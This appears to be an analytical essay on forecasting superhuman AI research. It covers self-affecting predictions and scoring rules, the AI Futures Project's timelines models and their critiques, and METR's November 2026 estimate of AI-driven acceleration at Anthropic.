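p = 0.6 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.6 and p = 0.4.

If the forecaster announces 60%, the true chance becomes 30%. If she then corrects her forecast to 30%, people relax and the true chance rises to 45%. If she keeps announcing the chance that her last forecast produced, her next forecasts will be 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%, and they will approach 40% because each is half as far from it as the one before. If each point added to the forecast lowered the true chance by more than a point, her corrections would instead grow larger.

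Machine-learning researchers ran into the same problem with predictive software. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" if it influences its own target. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Banks usually deal with such changes by retraining the software on new data. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining settles at a stable point, where the model is the best one for the data that its own use produces. This happens if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

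Perdomo's 2025 paper goes further and shows that a program can always learn to make calibrated predictions efficiently, however people react to them. But the program learns from the outcomes of many predictions. The first SAR will arrive only once, so a forecaster has to guess from similar cases how people will react to the forecast.

Even if she knows the reaction, a good scoring rule may not make her report the fixed point. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a report honest if it matches what the expert believes after making it. In the example, the honest report is 40%, and its expected Brier score is 0.24. But if she announces 42.5%, the true chance falls to 38.75% and her expected score improves slightly, to about 0.239. Her exaggeration makes the event easier to predict by moving its true chance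 further from 50%.

An error of two and a half points hardly matters, but Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors above 5–10% were common in their simulations. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report is almost never exactly the honest one. For a yes-or-no question, someone who knows how strongly the forecast can affect the outcome can design a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring report as close to the honest one as desired. This is impossible with more than two possible outcomes, as when the options are 2027, 2028 and later. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and built a simple class of rules that avoids this for yes-or-no questions.

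### Caution or a race

Some people worry that an AI warning will look foolish if it prevents the outcome it predicted. Others have the opposite worry, that telling companies and governments how close superhuman AI is will make them hurry to get it first. The table adds a hypothetical case of this second effect, in which each ten-percentage-point increase in the forecast raises the true probability by five points.

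| Announced chance of a SAR | True chance if warnings prompt caution (0.6 − 0.5p) | True chance if they speed up a race (0.2 + 0.5p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 60% |

Both reactions have the same fixed point, so an honest forecaster would announce 40% either way. Announcing 80% to frighten people would reduce the danger if they respond with caution but increase it if they respond by racing. The Brier score is also a bad guide when people respond by racing, because the forecaster gets her best expected score by announcing 0%. The true chance would then be 20%, so her forecast would be off by twenty points, but her expected score would be 0.20, which is better than the 0.24 she would get for honestly announcing 40%.

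Palacio-Vera's model suggests why people might react either way. He divides them into "hermits", who cooperate only if the common good is in danger, and "trackers", who cooperate only if others do. When disaster is forecast, hermits act to prevent it, but trackers can help bring it about, as they do in a bank run. A company is a hermit if it would accept limits once it believed the danger was real, and a tracker if it would hold back only when its rivals did. A confident forecast that everyone will race gives a tracker a reason to race. Merton described this pattern in 1948, using the example of two nations that become convinced war is inevitable. Each arms itself against the other's supposedly offensive moves, and the expectation helps to bring about the war.

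Where trackers dominate, there may be several correct forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's prediction influences whether a bank run happens, and any of 10%, 60% or 90% would turn out to be accurate if announced. The forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between 10% and 90%, so she has to decide which she would rather bring about.

It is hard to tell which reaction to AI warnings is stronger, since nobody can rerun 2025 without *AI 2027* and compare. Warnings probably do less to encourage racing among the leading companies than among everyone else. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted AGI within five years, so they hardly needed a warning that it might be close. Governments and investors had more room to change course, and they could move toward racing or restraint.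 Wording may matter too. A tracker who reads "A SAR is coming in 2027" has reason to think restraint is pointless, while "likely in 2027 unless we slow down" leaves open the possibility that others will hold back.

### Whether interested parties can forecast honestly

Most people who forecast AI in public benefit more from some answers than others. A company that says AGI is near becomes more attractive to investors and recruits. The same company might prefer to tell regulators that it is further from building anything dangerous. But its staff also see systems that nobody outside has seen, so it would be foolish to ignore their forecasts.

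An early date makes campaigners' cause more urgent and brings them attention and donations, but they lose credibility if the date passes and nothing happens. Many of them chose their work because they already expected AI to arrive soon, so their jobs may bias their forecasts but are also partly a result of them. Sceptics have reputations and audiences too, and someone known for saying that AI is overhyped will find it awkward to change their position publicly.

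Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two ways a predictor can do well: learning how people behave and steering them. Campaigners steer openly, which is honest unless they choose the number for its effect. One test is whether they publish figures that hurt their cause. The AI Futures Project did so in December 2025, when it released a new model with later dates. This doesn't prove its forecasts are unbiased, but a group that picked its numbers for their urgency would not have released that model.

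Such tests require dated probabilities, which a claim like "AGI is coming soon" lacks. The group keeps its dated forecasts online, with the settings that produced them. In November 2026 it reported that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had published estimates implying that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The group added that less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of its own model-based forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance.

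People who bet on their forecasts can lose money by exaggerating. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited people to bet against *AI 2027* and planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. But people who expect superhuman AI to upend the economy, or to kill them, have little use for winnings that arrive afterwards. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay at once and for the believer to repay a larger sum if the deadline passes without superhuman AI. The contract also needs a clause that cancels it if there is a slowdown, or believers who campaign for one will lose money if they succeed. The stakes are also usually too small to discourage exaggeration by the people with the largest financial interests, since someone whose company shares are worth billions can easily afford to lose $10,000.

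Outside scoring helps because forecasters who grade themselves can choose what to count, but it isn't always harsher. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's review, estimated that progress was only about a month behind the scenario by the end of September 2025, though the reviewer acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario less favorably for the whole year. The two reviews covered different periods and predictions, so the difference doesn't show that either was biased. Outside scoring would help most if the outsider chose the questions before anyone knew the answers.

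Forecasters can also keep their predictions separate from their recommendations. *AI 2027* presented itself as an attempt at predictive accuracy and disclaimed any recommendation. In the summer of 2026, the group published its policy plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and a post on domestic regulation separately from the timelines update by Lifland and colleagues. The November post separated the two less clearly, going from the forecast to the call for a pause within a paragraph. People who believe a disaster is close can reasonably say how to avoid it, but readers who oppose a pause should still be able to check the forecast. The November post allowed this by setting out several methods and their results, including an extrapolation that put the SAR in mid-2028, too late to fit the post's headline.

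## How the dates are computed, and what they depend on

The AI Futures Project publishes its calculations as well as its dates, so outsiders can check which assumptions affect the dates most. The main calculation has four parts: a measured trend in AI's abilities, a threshold at which AI could replace a company's programmers, an assumption about how the trend will continue, and an allowance for AI speeding up AI research. Measurements support the trend fairly well, but the other three parts depend heavily on judgement.

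### From a trend to a date

The trend comes from METR, which times people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task it can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best system's horizon was about 15 minutes when Lifland and Jurkovic published their model in April 2025.

The forecaster then chooses the horizon an AI would need to do all of a company's coding. METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and ready-made tests of success, which real projects often lack, so nobody knows what horizon would be enough. Lifland chose ten years and Jurkovic six weeks, although both were forecasting when the same superhuman coder would arrive. Extending the trend to the chosen horizon gives a first estimate of the date.

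The AI Futures Model, which replaced this one in December 2025, forecasts when the automated coder will arrive and ties the horizon to "effective compute" instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Effective compute, and with it the horizon, grows more slowly if companies can't keep buying chips and hiring researchers at the present rate, and faster if AI does part of the research.

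That second effect is a feedback loop. Better AI does more of the coding, which speeds up research and software improvement, so the next AI is better still. Two things slow the loop. Experiments need computing power as well as programmers, so even instant coding would leave researchers waiting for results. Improvements also get harder to find. The April 2025 model did not include the limit on computing power, and it was wrong about the effect of improvements getting harder to find. In that model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software improved twice as fast indefinitely.

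Getting from an automated coder to a SAR depends on research taste, which the forecasters estimate separately. With Lifland's median settings, if only research taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, and progress would slow without more computing power. In 38% of his simulations, each doubling took less time than the last, which is how the fastest intelligence explosions happen.

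The forecasters are unsure of nearly every input, so they give each one a probability distribution. A computer draws a value for each input, simulates AI development from those values, and records when the automated coder arrives. It repeats this many times (a Monte Carlo simulation). If the automated coder arrives by 2030 in 40% of the runs, the model's probability of arrival by 2030 is 40%. The forecasters then adjust the result by hand. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data, and Kokotajlo added a year to his.

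### Which assumptions move the date

A simplified calculation, which leaves out the feedback from automated research, illustrates how much each assumption matters but is not a forecast. Suppose the best AI has an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, the horizon doubles every 4 months, and an automated coder needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon must then grow 645-fold, which takes 9.3 doublings, or 37 months. Requiring three work-years instead adds only 1.6 doublings, or about 6 months.

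Now suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes t months and each later one takes d times as long as its predecessor, then

time for n doublings = t × (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d).

With t = 4 and d = 0.9, the horizon reaches one work-year after 25 months. As n grows, dⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time cannot exceed t ÷ (1 − d), which is 40 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at 40 months, whatever its starting value. Such growth is called superexponential, meaning faster than growth with any constant doubling time.

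| Length of successive doublings | Months to one work-year | Months to three work-years | Months to ten work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10% longer than the last | 57 | 73 | 94 |
| Each takes 4 months | 37 | 44 | 51 |
| Each takes 10% less time than the last | 25 | 27 | 29 |

Raising the threshold from one work-year to ten hardly changes the date if doublings speed up, but delays it by three years if they slow down. The three cases are hard to tell apart early on, because the horizon after the first year would be about 21, 25 or 32 hours, and METR's estimates are noisy.

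The full model is sensitive in the same way. Kokotajlo reported in December 2025 that switching to a constant doubling time moved his model's date for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034, although a doubling time of about 4 months brought it back to 2030. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa found that changing only the setting for how quickly doublings get easier or harder could move the date from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate that setting precisely.

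### titotal's critique

In June 2025, the computational physicist titotal published a long examination of the April model, including its code. The forecasters Lifland and Kokotajlo responded that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025).

Titotal mainly criticized the growth formula. The forecasters had given 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon became infinite after 45 months, and when he put 2030 into the formula he got a complex number. He thought such a strange curve needed strong evidence, but he found only a few sentences of intuition, such as the claim that two-month tasks aren't much harder than one-month tasks. He doubted this was true for AI, because AI learns from examples and there are many more examples of short tasks.

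Lifland and Kokotajlo replied with two arguments. The first was that METR measures a task by how long people need for it, so an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If a finite amount of progress can produce such an AI, the horizon must start doubling faster at some point. The second was that long tasks all draw on similar skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, while short tasks depend more on scattered specialist knowledge, so better planning should help with many long tasks at once. By December they thought 45% had been too low.

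The first argument doesn't show when the speed-up begins. An automated coder might need a horizon of a year, and growth could stay exponential until well past that. Lifland considers this conceivable but unlikely. He also estimated how hard successive doublings would be, without looking at what his estimates implied for the formula, and concluded that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons. His coding experience suggested that the effect would become substantial at tasks of weeks to months. He kept the formula because he found no better one that was as simple, but he reduced the typical speed-up per doubling from 10% to 8%. So, as he acknowledges, the assumption that matters most to the date still relies mainly on intuition.

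The next complaint was that the starting horizon made no difference to when the curve became infinite. A Reddit user had cut it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. The forecasters answered that a much weaker AI would be further back on the curve, where doublings take longer, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. That is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but the date still depends just as much on the present doubling time and the rate of speed-up. In the illustration above, changing that rate from 10% to 5% means the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months instead of 40.

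titotal also thought the model had far too many adjustable numbers for METR's 11 data points. He fitted two curves to the data about equally well, each with three adjustable numbers. One reached infinity by 2030, when the other had reached only a few months. He eventually drew six curves, which put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog. But they defended the complexity of their model: if they left out a factor that mattered, they would have to allow for it by intuition, where nobody could inspect it. This is a fair defence of showing one's working, though it doesn't give the data any more power to settle the extra numbers.

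The remaining complaints were about mismatches between the code, the text and the published graph:

- **Code.** Run backwards, the model implied that AI had made research slower in 2022 than it would have been with no AI at all. This was a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code multiplied the speed of research by 3.06, when Lifland had intended 1.87.
- **Text.** The write-up described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates instead. They replied that the text had mentioned an adjustment, agreed that it wasn't clear, and rewrote it. The new model doesn't use RE-Bench.
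- **Graph.** The curve on the *AI 2027* website didn't come from the model. Its caption had each doubling getting 15% easier, while the model used 10%, and the forecasters later found that a coding error had given it the wrong shape as well.

The forecasters apologised for the graph and issued a revised version. They added that the faulty curve had understated their case. The curve showed higher horizons for 2025 than the model's central path did, so new AI systems looked less impressive by comparison.

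Fixing the research-speed bug delayed the median by nine months. Lifland and Kokotajlo then made all the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had suggested, plus a few of their own. Lifland's model median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500 and added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They still rejected titotal's verdict that the model was bad, because even the corrected version showed a substantial chance of a superhuman coder in 2027.

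### A calculation or a check on a judgement

One defender of *AI 2027* thought titotal had mistaken the model's purpose. He argued that the forecasters already had general reasons to expect powerful AI soon, and used the model to check that their story didn't require a huge break from existing trends. This fits how they worked, since they chose the year before they finished the model and put roughly 5% as much effort into the timelines model as into the scenario.

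Another reader objected that if the result is very sensitive to the inputs and the forecaster picks the inputs that feel right, one might as well draw the graph by hand. He took the intuitions of well-informed people seriously, but as a different kind of evidence from a straightforward extrapolation. Lifland replied that he had tried not to tune the inputs to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent, and that the number of free inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast. He also said that the modelling had changed people's minds and was a large part of why Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028.

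If the model was a check, it was a weak one, because it had so many free inputs that it could have been made to agree with almost any date. Kokotajlo's change of mind shows that it had some influence. But a published median of "August 2027" suggests that the calculation is precise enough to distinguish August from the following spring, and a single bug shifted the result by more than that. It would have been better to report a rough check as "some time around 2027 to 2030, if our guesses are right".

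### Coding uplift and revenue

The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April 2026, still relied on the time horizon but changed two inputs. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, because new AI systems had continued the fast trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

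By August, Lifland and colleagues said the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how much doublings would speed up. Kokotajlo had also worried that METR would soon have to stop measuring horizons because long tasks are expensive to build and time. The group added two alternative methods, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

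Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the excess doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the forecast date for an automated coder is May 2028.

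The threshold matters less here than it does for the time horizon. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median figure in the full model, adds less than four months. The present uplift matters more, and estimates of it differ widely. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought its study was biased downwards because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave answers averaging 4. If the true figure were 1.2 and the other two estimates were unchanged, the automated coder would arrive a year later, in 2029.

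The growth rate comes largely from the same kind of survey. Anthropic employees' estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the excess over 1 doubled about every 2 months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because one of Anthropic's models, Mythos Preview, was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower. The employees probably exaggerate, but this doesn't affect the doubling time if they always exaggerate the excess by the same factor. If they exaggerated more as the AI improved, which is plausible, the estimated doubling time would be too short.

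One advantage of using revenue is that customers have to pay for what they say is useful. In the simple version the forecasters described in December 2025, the leading AI companies' combined revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters acknowledged that growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector had levelled off, and that it is unclear what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

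All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Lifland and colleagues found surprising and somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more impressive if the methods were independent. Each one sets only the amount of effective compute that an automated coder needs. The rest of the model is shared, and the same three people chose the inputs and the weight given to each method. Their overall forecasts that month, on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, were still far apart:

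| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three work together and use the same model, yet their 90th percentiles differ by forty years. They agree much more closely on the earliest plausible date for the automated coder than on the latest.

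### What a simulation can't capture

A simulation deals with uncertainty about parameters, the numbers that go into a model. If a forecaster doesn't know whether the doubling time is 3 months or 6, the computer tries values across that range, and the spread of dates reflects her uncertainty. But every run uses the same equations, so if they leave out something important, more runs won't correct the omission.

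Suppose a simulation gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2029. A forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the model is broadly right, and would put the probability at 30% if it is wrong. Her overall probability is (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 51%. The simulation can make the 60% more exact, but she has to estimate the 70% and the 30% herself. Lifland's manual adjustments are an informal version of this calculation.

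The change of model in December 2025 shows how much the forecast date can depend on the equations. With median settings, and doublings that speed up in both versions, the superhuman coder's arrival moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About one year of the five-year delay came from new parameter estimates, and another from slower expected growth in computing power and staff. Most of the remaining three came from changes to the equations: the forecasters allowed for improvements getting harder to find, assumed less help from AI before it can do all the coding, and included the computing power needed for experiments. The new model gave a 9% chance of a superhuman coder by the old model's median date.

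New data can narrow the uncertainty about parameters, but it doesn't always. When a reader asked whether another year of measurements should make the forecast more precise, the AI Futures Project answered that on average it should, but that evidence against short timelines could make it less precise. If the automated coder looks further off, the probability spreads over more years of the distribution's long tail.

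Testing whether the equations matter requires building a different model and comparing the answers, as Kwa did for METR in February 2026. His model has 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33, and it doesn't use the time horizon. It tracks f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People still have to do the rest, so research speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f). It goes twice as fast when AI does half the tasks and a hundred times as fast when AI does 99% of them. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%.

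Kwa meant most of his assumptions to be conservative. For example, he assumed that AI never automates everything and that superhuman research taste gives no separate boost. His median date for automating 99% of AI research was still 2032. Slower automation and faster-diminishing returns to research delayed that date the most, but it moved past 2036 only when both effects were strong. He concluded that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

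Kwa's result is good evidence that the AI Futures Model's broad conclusion doesn't depend on its complexity or on superexponential growth, but weaker evidence that the conclusion is right. He spent about 15 hours on his model and took many of its parameter values from other forecasters' models or from asking around. Both models also assume that growing effective compute leads to steadily more automation, so both would fail if it didn't. He also couldn't test his equations against the past, because before 2025 AI did too little of the research for its effect to show. More evidence of that effect came in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before and attributed most of the speed-up to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

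## What frequent revision says about a forecast

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates years later, and by November 2026 they had moved them years earlier again. A critic can say that dates that move this much were never worth much. The forecasters can answer that the evidence changed and that they had told readers to expect revisions in both directions. Deciding between these views requires knowing what caused each revision and how much that evidence should have changed a careful person's forecast.

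### The record of revisions

The AI Futures Project has published the history of both forecasters' medians for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) up to January 2026. The other figures below come from its later updates.

| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED-AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| TED-AI | July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
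| TED-AI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| TED-AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| TED-AI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| Automated coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| SAR | August 2026 | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| SAR | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

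The automated-coder figures for August assume development as fast as is technically feasible, and the November figures assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecast dates would be somewhat later without those assumptions. Kokotajlo's April 2026 forecast of 2028 was for a much weaker system than his forecast of 2028 a year earlier, so it isn't a return to his earlier view.

The reasons for the revisions matter as much as their size. Lifland moved his TED-AI median from 2031 to 2033 partly because he had corrected errors in his model and partly because of evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down. He moved it to 2035 after seeing early results from the replacement model. Much of this delay therefore came from problems already in his calculations when he published in April 2025. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by contrast, moved the dates earlier mainly because AI had progressed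 faster than the forecasters expected. New data can justify a revision without discrediting the earlier forecast, but a bug discredits it, because a more careful forecaster with the same evidence would have given a different date.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues said their timelines were slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident, because their modelling and evidence had improved. Less than three months later, Lifland brought his median for a SAR forward by about three years.

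### What METR found at Anthropic

The biggest reason for that change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and Anthropic's own analyses, and they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

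METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It based this on scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Its overall judgement was also "around twice the rate", but METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. This wider range is sensible because the confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that the index is a poor measure of progress.

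Part of the acceleration shows up only in models that outsiders can't use. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. The result also varies with the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's early models are too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

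METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. That is a reasonable argument for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, but it doesn't establish whether AI's share is 80% or 60%.

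Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains. According to The Indian Express, users of its best internal model said in informal polls that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the figure for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In an early-2025 study, programmers had overestimated their speed-up from AI by about 40 percentage points, according to a later survey by METR (2026). In that survey, METR also distinguishes speed from value. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts in an hour has worked very fast, but has gained little if only one was worth making.

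METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, and its staff were less sure about broader, vaguer work. They said they might have overestimated the acceleration because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, causes other than AI may matter more than they thought, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. They might also have underestimated it, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index had sometimes understated AI's practical effects. The team disagreed, and the headline figure is the view of most people who worked on the project.

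Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. In the same statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

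Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a motive to look fast, but it had also promised extra precautions once AI enabled it to make two years of progress in one. In August, its public report stated that the speed-up was not yet twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for extra precautions, and said that the public report understated the acceleration. A company would not pay for such findings, and they make it less likely that METR simply accepted Anthropic's account.

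### From a faster pace to a date

Lifland and colleagues responded on 10 November. A rough calculation reproduces their figure of 1.7 for the acceleration due to AI alone. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI added about 0.7, which gives a factor of 1.7. With METR's low figure of 1.3 for the total acceleration, AI's factor would be 1.24, and with its high figure of 3, it would be 2.6. If AI caused half of the increase instead of 80%, the 1.9 estimate would imply a factor of 1.45.

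A 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress implies a larger speedup in the employees' own work, since progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Lifland and colleagues found that the actual acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although their earlier review had found quantitative progress slower than in the story.

They then estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways:

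| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up software research per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
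| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line and trend methods all leave out further acceleration from automation. Including it would make their dates earlier. But these methods are no more independent than the August methods, because they rely heavily on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself.

The earliest date needs special care because even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given such an acceleration less than a 4% chance. The forecasters therefore had to discard nearly all of the simulated futures and rely on the rest. Those are a good guide if one of them describes what is happening, but they match the 1.7 only by accident if AI progress sped up for a reason missing from the model. When the forecasters also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the date became later. They looked for the reason the model had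 failed but reached no strong conclusion, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

The forecasters drew on these results for their overall view that a SAR is likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown, and for their estimate of a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

### Reasons for doubt

Ramez Naam's data on real work inside OpenAI and Google suggest the opposite. His view is consistent with METR's figure of 1.9, because that figure comes from benchmarks and he thinks AI looks better on benchmarks than it is at real work. METR's explanation is harder for him to accept. If AI were little use for research, something else must have doubled the pace for a year without faster growth in computing power. For example, Anthropic may have got better at training models for the skills that benchmarks test, in which case the scores would rise faster than the models'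 usefulness.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI gives some support to that possibility. It found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure came from a test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that companies hadn't focused their recent training on such conditions. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely because he considers those skills the most important for starting a feedback loop. An index of coding skills may be the best early sign of automated research and still exaggerate progress in other areas.

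Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, it may not double it again soon. Suppose that the last doubling took 12 months and that each new one needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. The next doubling then takes 9 months, because research runs at twice the speed, and the one after that takes less than 7. If each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, the next two take 18 and 27 months. Successive doublings get faster only if each needs less than twice as much research as the one before. We can learn little about this ratio by measuring today's speed. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Anthropic also redacted much of the analysis on which it relied, so outsiders can't judge how strong the feedback loop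 is.

Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting to METR's findings. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he explains that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can greatly change when things happen. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had come close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He also thinks any plan that depends on the crucial events happening by the end of 2027 is a bad one.

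### How far one surprise should move a forecaster

A result that a model gave a 4% chance is a reason to doubt the model, but how much doubt it justifies depends on the alternatives. Suppose a forecaster has 80% credence in a cautious model, which gave a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026. She has 20% credence in a faster model, which gave it a 30% chance. After observing the acceleration, her credence in the faster model should be

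(0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.04) = 0.06 ÷ 0.092 = 65%.

This is Bayes' rule. Suppose the faster model gives a 70% chance of a SAR in 2027 and the cautious one gives 10%. The observation then raises her overall probability from 22% to 49%. She can therefore change her forecast this much on one piece of evidence without having been careless before.

So far she has trusted the measurement completely. But METR could have chosen a bad baseline or given AI credit for something else. Suppose that a flawed study would report such an acceleration 30% of the time whichever model is right. The more likely she thinks a flaw was before she read the result, the less she should move:

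| Prior chance that the study is flawed | Credence in the faster model | Chance of a SAR in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 49% |
| 10% | 53% | 42% |
| 30% | 39% | 33% |
| 50% | 31% | 28% |
| 100% | 20% | 22% |

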